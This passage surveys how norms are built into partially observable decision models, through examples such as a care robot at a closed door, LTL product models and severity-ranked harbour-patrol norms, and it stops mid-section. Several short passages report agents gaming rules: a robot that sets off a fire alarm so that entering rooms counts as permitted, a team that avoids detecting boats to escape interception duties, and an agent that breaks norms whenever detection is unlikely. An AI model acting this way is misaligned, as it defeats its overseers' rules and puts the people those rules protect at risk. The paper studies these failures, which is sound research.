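# Norms and Ethical Constraints in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes

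## What a POMDP is and where a norm can enter it

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step without seeing the full state of the world. The model comes from operations research. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought it to a wide audience in artificial intelligence, using the example of a robot that crosses an office building and sometimes mistakes one corridor junction for another. Researchers have since used POMDPs for agents that must also follow rules of conduct, from bans written in formal logic to customs that a newcomer has to learn by watching. Partial observability makes such rules harder to follow because a rule often depends on a fact the agent cannot check. For example, a care robot that must never walk in on a resident may have only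 a fallible sensor for detecting whether someone is in the room.

### The model

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the simpler case, the agent always sees the current state. An MDP consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a), which gives the expected immediate reward. The "Markov" property means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of rewards. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually multiplies a reward that arrives t steps later by γᵗ, which keeps the sum finite even if the process never ends.

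A POMDP adds to an MDP a set Ω of observations and an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability that the agent observes o after action a leads to state s′. The agent receives o but never observes s′ directly.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In an MDP it can depend on the current state alone, but in a POMDP it generally needs memory. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) gives the example of a robot in a small grid world that must reach a goal without touching a hazard. Two cells look identical to the robot. If it chooses each move from its current observation only, it has no chance of succeeding. If it remembers its past moves, it can go east twice, which makes it more likely to be in the correct one of the two cells, and then turn south.

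The usual form of memory is a belief b, a probability distribution over the states. After action a and observation o, the agent replaces b with a new belief b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum carries the old belief through the action. The factor O(s′, a, o) then gives more weight to the states in which the observation was likely, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that nothing else in the agent's history would help it earn more, so a policy can map beliefs straight to actions. The expected reward of an action is then Σₛ b(s) R(s, a), the reward in each state weighted by the probability of that state. (Finding the best policy is far harder than in an MDP.)

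Actions that gather information, such as looking, asking or waiting at the door, are ordinary actions in a POMDP. They are worthwhile when they improve later choices by enough to outweigh the delay.

### What makes a rule a norm

In *Regulated MAS*, a chapter on systems of many agents under rules, Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013) distinguish regimentation, which makes violations impossible, from regulation, which leaves them possible and relies on agents to refrain. For example, a bank's software can ensure that no account is ever overdrawn, but the bank cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. A constraint that an agent cannot break, they argue, is more like a law of physics than a norm. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same idea in *NormGym*, a test of whether language-model agents can learn unfamiliar customs. They define a norm as a public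 classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by sanctions, that leaves agents able to perform the forbidden action.

In a POMDP, the transition function encodes physical constraints such as walls. A norm does not change the transitions. Designers can instead add it to the reward as a penalty, impose it as a condition on which policies are acceptable, or make it part of the hidden state for the agent to infer.

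Designers can also enforce a norm by deleting the forbidden action, but partial observability limits where they can do this. In the definition that Kwiatkowska and colleagues use, states that look the same must offer the same actions, because otherwise the agent could tell them apart by the actions available. If "enter" disappeared whenever the room was occupied, the robot would know whether someone was inside. Designers can therefore remove "enter" only if they remove it for both occupied and empty rooms.

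The basic kinds of norm have short definitions. Nickles and Rettinger (2009), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with Behavioral Norms*, use a marker V for undesirable states:

- **Prohibition:** an action is forbidden if V holds in every state to which it can lead. Smoking on a hospital ward is an everyday case.
- **Obligation:** an action is obligatory if leaving it undone is forbidden, as with returning a library book on time.
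- **Permission:** an action is permitted if it is not forbidden.

These definitions depend on the agent's actual state. "Enter" is forbidden when the room is occupied and permitted when it is empty, but the robot does not know which state it is in.

Practical rules for robots tend to have exceptions, and these also depend on facts a robot can misread, such as whether a person assents, is undressed or is distressed. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives examples for a home-care robot. At mealtime the robot must inform the user within ten minutes, unless the user is occupied, in which case it reminds them later. If it finds someone on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call during that time. *Fuzzy Representation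 of Norms* (2026) includes a healthcare rule that the robot opens the curtains on request unless the user is undressed, with a further exception if the user is highly distressed.

A contrary-to-duty obligation covers what to do once another norm has been broken. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives two examples: "If the books are late, you must pay a fine" and the duty to apologise after hurting a friend. For the care robot, it might be "if you have walked in on someone, leave at once". Such norms matter because agents do fail, but they are hard to formalise. These four statements seem consistent: you ought to keep your promise; it ought to be that if you keep it, you do not apologise; if you do not keep it, you ought to apologise; you do not keep it. But they lead to a contradiction in standard deontic logic, the best-known logic of duty, because the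 first two entail that you ought not to apologise and the last two entail that you ought to. McNamara and Prakken, in their introduction to the field, describe attempts to repair this by tying duties to time, to the agent's decisions, or to what is known about violations. Partial observability adds a practical problem. If the robot backs out of a dark room without learning whether anyone was there, it does not know whether the contrary-to-duty obligation has come into force.

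### A care robot at a closed door

Suppose a care home forbids its robot to enter a private room while someone is inside. The robot starts with a belief of 0.2 that the room is occupied. Its sensor is right 90% of the time, whether or not anyone is there, and using it changes nothing in the room.

The sensor reads "empty", which has probability 0.1 if the room is occupied and 0.9 if it is empty. Multiplying each by the prior probability of that state gives 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the belief that someone is inside falls to 0.02 ÷ 0.74, about 0.027. A second "empty" reading lowers it to about 0.003. After k "empty" readings in a row, the belief is 1 ÷ (1 + 4 × 9ᵏ). If the first reading had been "occupied", the belief would have risen to about 0.69, and an "empty" reading after that would have returned it to 0.2.

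These figures assume that the sensor's errors are independent. If the sensor always misses a person asleep under a blanket, the second look adds much less than calculated. The figures also assume that nobody walks in between the two looks. If an empty room has a 1% chance of becoming occupied in that time, the belief after the second look is 0.0042 instead of 0.0031.

The home's rule is about who is in the room, but the robot can act only on its belief about who is there. Moral philosophers face the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* retells a case in which a doctor can treat a skin complaint with one of three drugs. The first will relieve it. Of the other two, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. Given what she knows, she ought to prescribe the first drug,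 even though it is certain not to be the best of the three. A rule about facts therefore needs a version that refers to what the agent believes, and the robot's rule could be rewritten this way in at least three forms.

A norm against entering an occupied room can take three forms. The first is a penalty. The robot gets a reward of 1 for doing the task inside the room, whether or not anyone is there, and 0 for staying out, but it loses reward for entering an occupied room. The second limits the probability that the robot violates the norm. The third forbids the robot from entering if there is any chance that the room is occupied.

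| "Empty" readings in a row | Belief that the room is occupied | Value of entering, penalty 20 | Value of entering, penalty 50 | Limit of 5% | Limit of 1% | Ban on any risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | −3 | −9 | stay out | stay out | stay out |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.46 | −0.35 | enter | stay out | stay out |
| 2 | 0.0031 | 0.94 | 0.85 | enter | enter | stay out |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.99 | 0.98 | enter | enter | stay out |

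Entering after one "empty" reading is better than staying out if the penalty is 20, but worse if it is 50, in which case the robot needs a second reading. Even at 20, the robot may do better to look again before entering. Entering only if the second reading is also "empty" raises its expected value from about 0.46 to 0.82, so the second look is worthwhile if taking it reduces the expected value by less than about 0.36.

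For a single entry, a penalty works like a probability limit equal to the task reward divided by the penalty, which is 5% in one case and 2% in the other. Unlike a fixed limit, it rises with the reward. If the robot were carrying urgent medicine worth 60, a penalty of 50 would let it enter even when it was certain that someone was inside. That may be what the home wants, or it may be what the rule was meant to prevent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to keep the ban firm by capping the total value of everything else and setting the penalty above the cap. If saving lives can never count for more than 100 and killing an innocent person counts for −1,000, no number of lives saved justifies a killing that is certain, though a risk of up to 10% may be acceptable.

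A fixed limit does not change with the reward, but someone has to choose it, and it is hard to say why 1% is right and 2% is not. Several choices can also break the limit together even though each one respects it. Suppose the limit is 5%, and a single "empty" reading leaves a 2.7% risk that a room is occupied. The robot may enter either of two such rooms, but if it enters both, the chance that at least one is occupied is 5.3%. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, raises this objection to any view that combines an absolute ban with a threshold, because two acts can each be permissible, whether or not the other is done, and yet be impermissible together. One reply is to count the risk to each resident separately. That handles the two rooms, but the problem returns if the robot visits the same resident every day. A per-resident limit also favours spreading small risks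 over many people, even when the robot is almost sure to walk in on someone.

Under the ban on any risk, the robot never enters the room. Each "empty" reading makes its belief that the room is occupied about nine times smaller, but no number of readings makes it zero. A better sensor would help only if it had some reading that it could never give when a person is present. Huemer calls the general position zero risk tolerance and finds it absurdly demanding, since almost any act has some chance of being of the forbidden kind. If the ban instead applies only when the robot is certain that the room is occupied, it never applies, because a robot with this sensor is never certain of that either.

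I think the penalty and the limit are both defensible here, and the choice depends on whether an important enough errand should justify an entry.

### Hidden facts and hidden norms

So far the robot has known the rule but has been missing a fact about the world. Nickles and Rettinger work on this kind of problem, where the norms are stated in advance and the state of the world is uncertain.

The robot can also be uncertain about the rule. A newly arrived robot might see perfectly well who is in each room but not know whether this home forbids entering occupied rooms. It starts with a belief of 0.2 that the home does. Then it sees a nurse enter an occupied room, and nobody reacts. If an unchallenged entry has a probability of 0.9 in a home that permits the practice and 0.1 in one that forbids it, the robot's belief that the rule exists falls to 0.027. A second such entry lowers it to 0.003.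 The update is the same as before, with "the home forbids this" in place of "the room is occupied".

An engineer can measure a sensor's error rate on a bench, but to learn a norm, the robot needs a list of candidate norms and a model of how people behave under each, which supplies the probabilities. A norm missing from the list can never gain any probability. However, what the robot learns about the norm applies to every room in the building, while a sensor reading is only about one door. Li and colleagues study a setting where only the norm is hidden, and the newcomer sees the whole environment, the other agents' actions and every sanction.

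*Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) goes further and puts the "true" ethical utility function in the hidden state. Philosophers would separate this from the care-home case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves "moral uncertainty" for doubt about fundamental moral principles. On that usage, a care home's custom is an empirical fact, which a newcomer can learn by seeing who gets told off. It is much less clear what observations could be evidence about a moral principle. A POMDP still needs an observation function, so the designers have to decide in advance what will count as evidence about right and wrong.

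## Rules written in logic and compiled into the model

The most direct way to make a POMDP agent follow a norm is to write the norm as a logical formula and build it into the model before the agent acts. Nickles and Rettinger sketched several ways to do this in 2009. Most later work uses a different logic, designed to describe sequences of events, because many norms concern what an agent must do after something happens.

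### Marking the states that count as violations

Nickles and Rettinger add a knowledge base of formulas to an ordinary POMDP. Their logic has one modal operator, [α]φ, which means that φ holds after every possible outcome of action α. They mark undesirable states with V, so "α is forbidden" becomes [α]V. The action α can be a sequence of steps, so they can forbid a sequence even if each step is harmless by itself. For example, a care home may let its robot lift a resident and let it drive out of the front door, but forbid it to do one after the other.

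The agent can use the knowledge base to correct its beliefs. If the formulas rule out a state, the agent sets that state's probability to zero and rescales the others so that they sum to one. For example, a robot might assign a probability of 0.5 to being in the kitchen, 0.3 to the corridor and 0.2 to the linen store. If the knowledge base implies that the robot cannot be in the store because the door is locked, the probabilities become 0.625 for the kitchen and 0.375 for the corridor. This correction requires certain knowledge, so it does not help the robot at the closed door.

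Norms affect the choice of actions. To forbid a single action, Nickles and Rettinger replace its reward with a negative number in every state. This suits an unconditional norm, such as a ban on opening the medicine cabinet. If a norm applies only in some states, such as those where a room is occupied, designers would have to lower the reward only in those states, which gives the penalty from the closed-door example. Nickles and Rettinger wanted to impose hard constraints, which nothing can override, but they acknowledge that lowering a reward only makes a violation less likely.

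Forbidden sequences are harder to handle. A finished policy can be represented as a diagram in which each node holds an action and arrows show which node follows each observation. Designers can delete the path that completes the forbidden sequence, but the agent will still start the sequence and stop before the last step. The care robot would lift the resident, drive to the front door and stand there holding them. Nickles and Rettinger call this the major shortcoming of the approach and think sending the agent to a random node instead would be no better.

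They find it more promising to lower, during the policy search, the value of the beliefs that the agent reaches by completing the sequence. Because a belief's value includes the value of what follows, this also lowers the value of the earlier steps and makes the agent less likely to start the sequence.

The paper contains no implementation or experiments, and Nickles and Rettinger acknowledge its limitations. They have no general way to match the states of a POMDP to the worlds that the logic describes, though designers could label some states by hand. The belief corrections work only for single actions, because a POMDP state does not record history. All norms count equally. The logic can express sanctions but not rewards. They also had no application with realistic norms that was small enough for the POMDP solvers of the time.

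### Adding a record of the norm to the state

Linear temporal logic (LTL) can supply the missing history because its formulas describe whole sequences of events. □φ means that φ is always true from now on, ◇φ that φ will be true at some point, ○φ that φ will be true at the next step, and φ U ψ that ψ will be true at some point and φ stays true until then.

A norm for the care robot might be □(fall → (¬enter U call)). In words, whenever the robot finds someone on the floor, it must not enter another room until it has called for help.

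Software can translate such a formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads events one at a time and keeps only the information that matters for the norm. The automaton for this norm needs three states and starts in "clear". Finding someone on the floor moves it to "call due", and calling for help moves it back. Entering another room while a call is due moves it to "broken", which it never leaves. A robot that stands beside the resident forever, neither calling nor leaving, also breaks the norm, though not at any single moment. To cover this case, an acceptance condition counts a sequence of events as satisfying the norm only if the automaton keeps returning to "clear" or stays there.

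The product model pairs every state of the POMDP with every state of the automaton. With a three-state automaton, a building with 16 rooms becomes a model with 48 states, such as "kitchen, call due". Entering the next room can be acceptable from one of the kitchen's three versions and a violation from another. The product is itself a POMDP, so designers can use existing POMDP methods on it. They usually attach a reward to the accepting states, so that an agent that maximises reward also tends to satisfy the formula.

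*Model-free Motion Planning of Autonomous Agents for Complex Tasks in Partially Observable Environments* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2023) combines this construction with reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves its policy by trial and error. The agent does not know the transition and observation probabilities, so it cannot calculate a belief. Instead, it uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next. In the grid-world tests, the network received the last five observations and the last three automaton states, and estimated the long-run reward of each action.

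One test used a 10 × 10 grid. The agent moved in its chosen direction with probability 0.9 and slipped sideways otherwise. It observed its own cell with probability 0.9 and a neighbouring cell otherwise. It had to visit area a and then area b repeatedly, without ever entering certain trap cells. In a second test, a simulated robot had to carry documents from a printer room to an office while staying out of a storage room. It could detect only a wall, hallway, door or window on each side, so two of the offices looked identical.

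In the sample paths that Li and colleagues show, the agent completed these tasks after 15,000 training episodes in the grid and 10,000 in the office. When they let the office robot look in only one random direction at a time, it went back and forth in the hallway before finding the printer room. They report reward curves but no success rates, so it is unclear how often the agent entered a forbidden place.

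Li and colleagues also assume that the agent always receives the correct label for its current state, which makes the most important part of the problem fully observable. Labels are the events that the automaton reads, such as "printer room" or "storage room". The agent therefore always knows whether it has kept the norm, even when it is unsure which cell it is in. For the care robot, "occupied" would be a label. If the robot received this label before entering, it would not need a sensor. If it received the label on entering, it would learn about each violation just after committing it.

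*Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Constraints for Partially-Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Bozkurt and Pajic, 2021) avoids this assumption by writing formulas about the agent's belief. It uses a variant of LTL for probability distributions over states, and combines the automaton with a model whose states are the agent's beliefs. A designer could then write the 5% limit from the closed-door example as a formula. The agent can always check such a rule because it knows its own belief. But there are infinitely many possible beliefs, which makes searching for a policy harder than with a finite set of rooms.

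### Hard and soft constraints in a clinic

Junchao Li, Mingyu Cai and Shaoping Xiao applied the product model to ethical rules in *Reinforcement learning-based motion planning in partially observable environments under ethical constraints* (2024). They write obligations and prohibitions in LTL alongside the task, as hard constraints, and treat permissions as soft constraints that change the reward.

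Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of Human-AI Interaction in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the method with a medical clinic, modelled as a 4 × 4 grid. A robot collects supplies from an equipment room, delivers them to treatment room a or c, recharges, and starts again. It must never enter the storage room, S. The formula for the task is:

□◇(Equip ∧ ◇((a ∨ c) ∧ ◇Chrg)) ∧ □¬S

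The ethical rule covers medical waste that patients sometimes throw into a bin in the hallway, which the model gives a probability of 10% at any time. When the bin's sensor detects such waste, the robot must take it to a disposal point at the front desk. As a hard constraint, the rule is □(Waste → ○FD). The operator ○ ("next") seems to mean the next labelled place the robot visits, because Xiao and colleagues describe a robot that breaks off a delivery, drives to the front desk and then resumes its work. Read literally, the formula would require the robot to be at the front desk one move after the detection.

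In the soft version, the robot receives a penalty of 0.01 for every move it makes while the waste awaits disposal. An ordinary move carries a penalty of 0.1, and reaching an accepting state earns a reward of 1. One extra move is thus penalized as much as ten moves of delay. In one example, the robot recharges first and deals with the waste afterwards. The rule works more like a weak obligation than the permission Xiao and colleagues say it is, because a mere permission would carry no penalty for leaving the waste.

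For the soft version, they show a reward curve and two sample paths, one with waste in the bin and one without. They do not give the proportion of runs in which the robot dealt with the waste or how long it took.

They also write that automaton-based model checking guarantees the hard constraints, but the learning method does not justify such a strong claim. The robot maximises expected reward, and breaking a hard constraint moves the automaton to a state in which the robot can earn no more reward for the task. The robot therefore loses the reward it would have earned later, but a large enough immediate gain can outweigh that loss.

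Suppose each delivery is worth 1 and moving carries no penalty. A corridor past the storage room takes ten moves, with a 1% chance on each trip that the robot slips into the forbidden room. A detour takes twenty moves and carries no risk. With a discount factor of 0.98, which Li and colleagues used in a grid world, the corridor is worth about 4.2 and the detour about 2.0. The robot will use the corridor, even though it is certain to slip eventually if it keeps doing so. The detour is better only if the discount factor is above about 0.999.

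A learned network adds another source of error because it only approximates the best policy. *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) notes that earlier recurrent-network methods perform well but offer no formal guarantees. A guarantee would require checking the finished policy separately or adding a filter such as a shield, which removes dangerous actions before the agent can choose them.

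### Deadlines

Some norms have time limits, such as the care robot's four minutes to call emergency support. LTL can only count single steps, which is awkward for long intervals. *Reinforcement learning with timed constraints for robotics motion planning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces LTL with metric interval temporal logic, in which ◇ can carry an interval, so ◇ with the interval [10, 15] means "at some point between 10 and 15 steps from now".

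Their partially observable test again uses a 10 × 10 grid with observations that are right 90% of the time, but the agent now slips sideways on 20% of moves. It must reach a between steps 10 and 15 and b between steps 25 and 30. Arriving too early or too late counts as a failure. The agent earns 100 for completing both visits on time and nothing otherwise. The trained policy succeeded in about 90% of a large number of trials.

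This is the only success rate reported for any of these product-model experiments, and it is for a delivery-style task, not an ethical norm. Wang and colleagues write that policies from the product model satisfy the time limits "by construction", but their own agent missed them in about one trial in ten, which would be unacceptable for an emergency call whatever the cause. They attribute the failures to slips and wrong observations. That is plausible, but it is hard to know how much of the shortfall comes from the training without the success rate of the best possible policy.

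The method also uses a single clock for all the time limits, which works when every interval starts at the beginning of the task. It would cause problems for a robot that finds one resident on the floor and another two minutes later, since each discovery starts its own four-minute limit. Wang and colleagues suggest adding separate clocks but note that the product model can already grow rapidly as the number of timed goals increases.

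### Weighing norms that conflict

A product model for several norms can fail to distinguish between policies when the agent cannot satisfy all the norms. Every policy then has zero probability of full compliance, so a policy that breaks one minor rule scores the same as one that breaks them all.

In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) resolve conflicts between norms by letting the agent suspend norms at a penalty. Each norm consists of an LTL formula and a weight. At every time step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and decides which norms to suspend. While a norm is suspended, its automaton stays in its current state, so nothing that happens during that step counts as a violation of that norm. Each step of suspension adds a penalty equal to the norm's weight, with later penalties discounted, and the agent looks for the policy with the lowest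 expected total penalty.

Their example is a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that shares its rooms with a person. It has four norms:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or allow them to be injured | 40,000 |

Some messes injure anyone who enters the room without a warning from the robot. Suppose a person is speaking and may be about to walk into such a mess. Interrupting means suspending the rule about talking for one step, which carries a penalty of 5. If an injury counts as suspending the rule against injuries for one step, with a penalty of 40,000, the robot should interrupt whenever the chance of injury is above 5 ÷ 40,000, or 1 in 8,000. It should likewise accept one step of damage to itself to avert a chance of injury above 0.5%. These trade-offs seem sensible,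 but they depend entirely on the numbers the designers picked. A strict ranking of norms by severity needs no such numbers, but it cannot weigh a small chance of a serious violation against a certain minor one.

The approach requires much more computation as the number of norms grows. The agent can suspend each norm separately, so the model has to track a separate automaton for each one. With ten norms and three automaton states per norm, the state space is 3¹⁰ = 59,049 times as large as it would be without norms, so the 16-room building would need 944,784 states. The agent also has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to keep or suspend the ten norms at each step. Some combinations may never occur, which reduces the computation in practice, but each additional three-state norm can still triple the number of states and double the number of choices.

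Ten simple bans that the agent must obey without exception need only two automaton states, because designers can merge them into a single ban on doing any of the ten things. The number of states grows when norms require a memory of earlier events or when each norm must be accounted for separately.

Kasenberg and Scheutz use an MDP, so their robot can see where the person is and whether they are speaking. In a POMDP, it would have to decide whether to suspend a norm without being sure that the norm applied.

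### What temporal logic leaves out

In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld, a researcher at TU Wien, argues that linear temporal logic (LTL) is ideal for straightforward safety constraints but less suitable for legal and ethical norms. Of the LTL-based methods reviewed in the paper, only Kasenberg and Scheutz's deals explicitly with normative reasoning, and it is limited to direct conflicts between weighted norms.

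Contrary-to-duty obligations are the main example. AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) illustrates them with two driving rules. Drivers must always keep 10 metres from the vehicles in front and behind. If the vehicle behind is closer than that, they should slow down to leave more space in front.

LTL can express both rules, as □gap and □(¬gap → slow), but a problem arises when an agent tries to maximise its chance of satisfying them together. The second formula has no effect while the gap is large enough. Once the gap becomes too small, the first formula is permanently false, so the chance of satisfying both is zero whatever the agent does. Slowing down is then no better than speeding up, even though the second rule was written for this situation.

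Suspending norms solves part of this problem. The agent could accept a penalty to suspend the distance rule while the gap is too small, and the duty to slow down would stay in force. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) points out that Kasenberg and Scheutz do not discuss contrary-to-duty obligations or permissions, but their mechanism appears able to handle a simple case like this one.

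Permissions that create exceptions are harder to express in LTL. The healthcare robot's curtain rule has an exception for an undressed user and a further exception for distress, and an LTL formula has to describe the combined result of all three clauses. If the care home adds a fourth clause, someone has to work out how it interacts with the others and rewrite the formula. Logics designed for norms can store the rule and its exceptions separately and derive what applies in each case. For certain systems of norms, Neufeld's doctoral dissertation offers a compromise method that first derives the permitted behaviour and then produces a matching LTL specification.

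Another response is the restraining bolt, a separate component that monitors events and adds a reward or penalty when a formula becomes true. For the driving rules, one bolt could penalize the car for every moment that the gap is too small, and another could add a further penalty if the car fails to slow down at such a moment. Slowing down then remains the better choice even after the car has broken the first rule. The 2025 work that AIhub presents combines restraining bolts with multi-objective reinforcement learning, which keeps a separate score for each norm instead of adding everything into one reward. This makes it easier to prioritize one norm over another. But bolts still work through penalties, which have to be large enough that the task reward never outweighs them.

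*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) builds on Neufeld's later designs, in which a separate module judges the agent's behaviour. In Alcaraz's system, advisers represent stakeholders such as the user, the manufacturer and the police, and each supplies arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation. One argument can defeat a norm, and another can defeat that argument and restore the norm, as in the exception to the curtain rule's exception. Writing these arguments by hand is laborious, so Alcaraz adds an algorithm that extracts them from data.

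Alcaraz also identifies a risk called norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to game norms that have exceptions. A robot that is allowed to enter private rooms only during a fire alarm could learn to set off the alarm. It could then enter without breaking the rule, so a system that only counted violations of that rule would not detect the problem.

These replies all assume that the agent, or the module supervising it, can see the facts that determine which norms apply. Neufeld's supervised agent receives labels for each state it visits. Alcaraz's advisers build their arguments from the facts of the current state, and the work on restraining bolts for norms also uses fully observed models. The methods with the richest treatment of norms therefore offer little help when those facts are hidden. Among the POMDP methods, those that use recurrent networks assume correct labels or a known automaton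 state, and Wang, Bozkurt and Pajic's formulas about beliefs are still a form of temporal logic.

A robot that has backed out of a dark room without learning whether anyone was there needs a logic that handles both beliefs and contrary-to-duty obligations. Nickles and Rettinger noted that their logic would need a belief operator and a probability distribution over states to represent beliefs explicitly, and they left these out. Even with these additions, designers would have to decide how likely a violation must be before the contrary-to-duty obligation applies. Suppose the robot owes an apology if it walked in on someone, and failing to give an apology that is due is ten times as bad as apologising to an empty room. The robot should then apologise whenever the probability that someone was there is above 1 in 11. If it believes that probability is 0.2, it should apologise even though the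 room was probably empty.

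## A team of agents with norms ranked by severity

The Normative Dec-POMDP handles both hidden facts and contrary-to-duty obligations. A Dec-POMDP, or decentralised POMDP, is a POMDP in which several agents share one goal but each acts on its own observations. *Decision Theoretic Norm-Governed Planning* (Gasparini, Norman and colleagues, 2016) proposed the normative version, and *Severity-Sensitive Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Planning* (Gasparini, Norman and Kollingbaum, 2018) gave the full account. The agents have no task besides keeping their norms. Designers state which norms are more serious than others, without assigning numerical penalties, and a planner looks for policies that avoid the most serious violations.

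In some earlier models, an agent weighs the gain from breaking a norm against the expected loss from a sanction. *Reasoning about Norm Compliance with Rational Agents* (Fagundes, Billhardt and Ossowski, 2010) describes a self-interested agent that breaks a norm whenever it expects to gain by doing so. The agent makes a copy of its MDP in which a sanction has taken effect, for example by removing some of its actions. A forbidden action moves the agent into the copy with the probability that someone detects the violation, and otherwise the agent stays in the original. If the violation is worth 10 and the sanction would reduce later rewards by 40, the agent breaks the norm when the chance of detection is below 25%. Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues used a similar model, the Normative Markov Decision Process, to let an agent estimate the value and risks of an electronic contract before signing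 it. Both models assume that the agent sees the full state.

### Five norms for guarding a harbour

In Gasparini and colleagues' example, a drone, a helicopter and sometimes a patrol boat guard a restricted area outside a harbour. They have five norms:

| Norm | What it requires | Severity of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Drone watch | A drone always monitors the restricted area | Low |
| Helicopter watch | If no drone is monitoring the area, a helicopter does | Medium |
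| Interception | If an agent detects an unauthorised boat, at least one agent intercepts it | High |
| Report | If an agent detects an unauthorised boat and nobody intercepts it, someone reports it to headquarters | High |
| Secrecy | The drone does not reveal its location | Low |

Helicopter watch is a contrary-to-duty obligation that applies when the team violates the drone watch norm, and the duty to report applies when the team violates the interception norm. The agents cannot always keep every norm, because a drone that intercepts a boat reveals its location and the helicopter cannot monitor and intercept at the same time.

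The severity order is partial and does not rank drone watch against secrecy. Software uses it to rank "possible worlds", which are combinations of facts such as who is monitoring and who is intercepting. World A is better than world B if A keeps at least one norm that B breaks, and every norm that only A breaks is less severe than some norm that only B breaks. For example, a world in which the drone intercepts the boat while the helicopter monitors breaks drone watch and secrecy. It is still better than a world in which the drone monitors and the team only reports the boat, because the second world breaks the interception norm, which is more severe than either.

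A world has rank 1 if no world is better. Otherwise its rank is one more than the highest rank among the worlds that are better than it. When an unauthorised boat is in the area, this gives 15 ranks:

| Monitoring and secrecy | Boat intercepted | Boat only reported | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone monitors unseen | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| Team breaks either drone watch or secrecy | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| Team breaks both, but the helicopter monitors | 3 | 8 | 13 |
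| Nobody monitors, drone unseen | 4 | 9 | 14 |
| Nobody monitors, drone revealed | 5 | 10 | 15 |

Because the ranks are assigned to states of the world, the planner can average them over the states the team might be in. A contrary-to-duty obligation can therefore affect the agents' plans even when they are not certain that they have broken a norm.

Two of the norms use the word "detects". If the duty to intercept a boat really depended on detecting it, the team could reduce its risk of the gravest violations by not looking for boats, and this would be worth breaking the less severe monitoring norms. This would be a case of the norm avoidance that Alcaraz describes. The formal version avoids the problem by assuming that a boat is present and that the duty to intercept it applies.

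### Why the ranks cannot serve as penalties

The simplest way to turn the ranks into rewards would be to subtract each state's rank from the team's score. Gasparini and colleagues show what goes wrong with three histories of three steps each, in a case where the worst rank is 6:

| History | Ranks of the states visited | Sum of penalties | Value in powers of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 6, 1 | −8 | −1 − 2ε⁵ |
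| B | 4, 4, 1 | −9 | −2ε² − ε⁵ |
| C | 4, 3, 3 | −10 | −ε² − 2ε³ |

Only history A includes the worst kind of state, but adding the penalties still makes A the best history because two mild states offset the severe one.

To prevent this, Gasparini and colleagues borrow a method from *Qualitative MDPs and POMDPs* (Bonet and Pearl, 2013), which developed it for problems in which designers know quantities only roughly. They write rewards in powers of ε, a positive quantity smaller than any ordinary positive number. A state of rank r has a reward of −ε^(w−r), where w is the worst rank, so the worst state has a reward of −1 and the next worst has a reward of −ε. To compare two histories, the planner first counts their visits to the worst rank, and it compares visits to the next rank only if those counts are equal. One visit to a more severe rank therefore outweighs any number of visits to less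 severe ranks. C is now the best history and A the worst. B is worse than C because it visits rank 4 twice.

The argument for severity levels comes partly from law. Under the principle of fair labelling, the law should divide offences into categories that reflect the kind and seriousness of the wrongdoing, as with misdemeanours and felonies in the United States. Security classifications work in a similar way. Gasparini and colleagues think it would be a fallacy to conclude that ten leaks of Secret documents are as bad as one leak of a Top Secret document, even if the Top Secret leak carries ten times the punishment of a Secret one. They also give a practical reason for using levels. Authorities set sanctions after the event, when they know the circumstances, so an agent deciding what to do may know only that some violations are worse than others.

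This supports using ordered categories, but not the claim that no number of lesser offences can equal a graver one. A legal system can label theft and assault differently without holding that a million thefts matter less than one minor assault. An agent unsure how much worse one violation is than another could consider a range of ratios instead of treating the ratio as infinite. Cornford (2022), in *Beyond Fair Labelling*, argues that fair labelling should not be the only or even the main principle for dividing up offences.

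### Planning from the worst violation down

Computing even a near-optimal plan for a Dec-POMDP is extremely hard (NEXP-complete), so Gasparini and colleagues adapt an approximate method called point-based policy generation. It starts at the last time step and works backwards. At each step it selects some beliefs the team might plausibly hold, builds candidate policies for them and keeps only the best few (two in the experiments).

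The method improves a candidate by adjusting one agent at a time while the others' policies stay fixed. It chooses the probability that the agent follows each available plan after each observation. Choosing these probabilities is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. But an ordinary linear program maximises a single number, and the team's value has one number for each rank.

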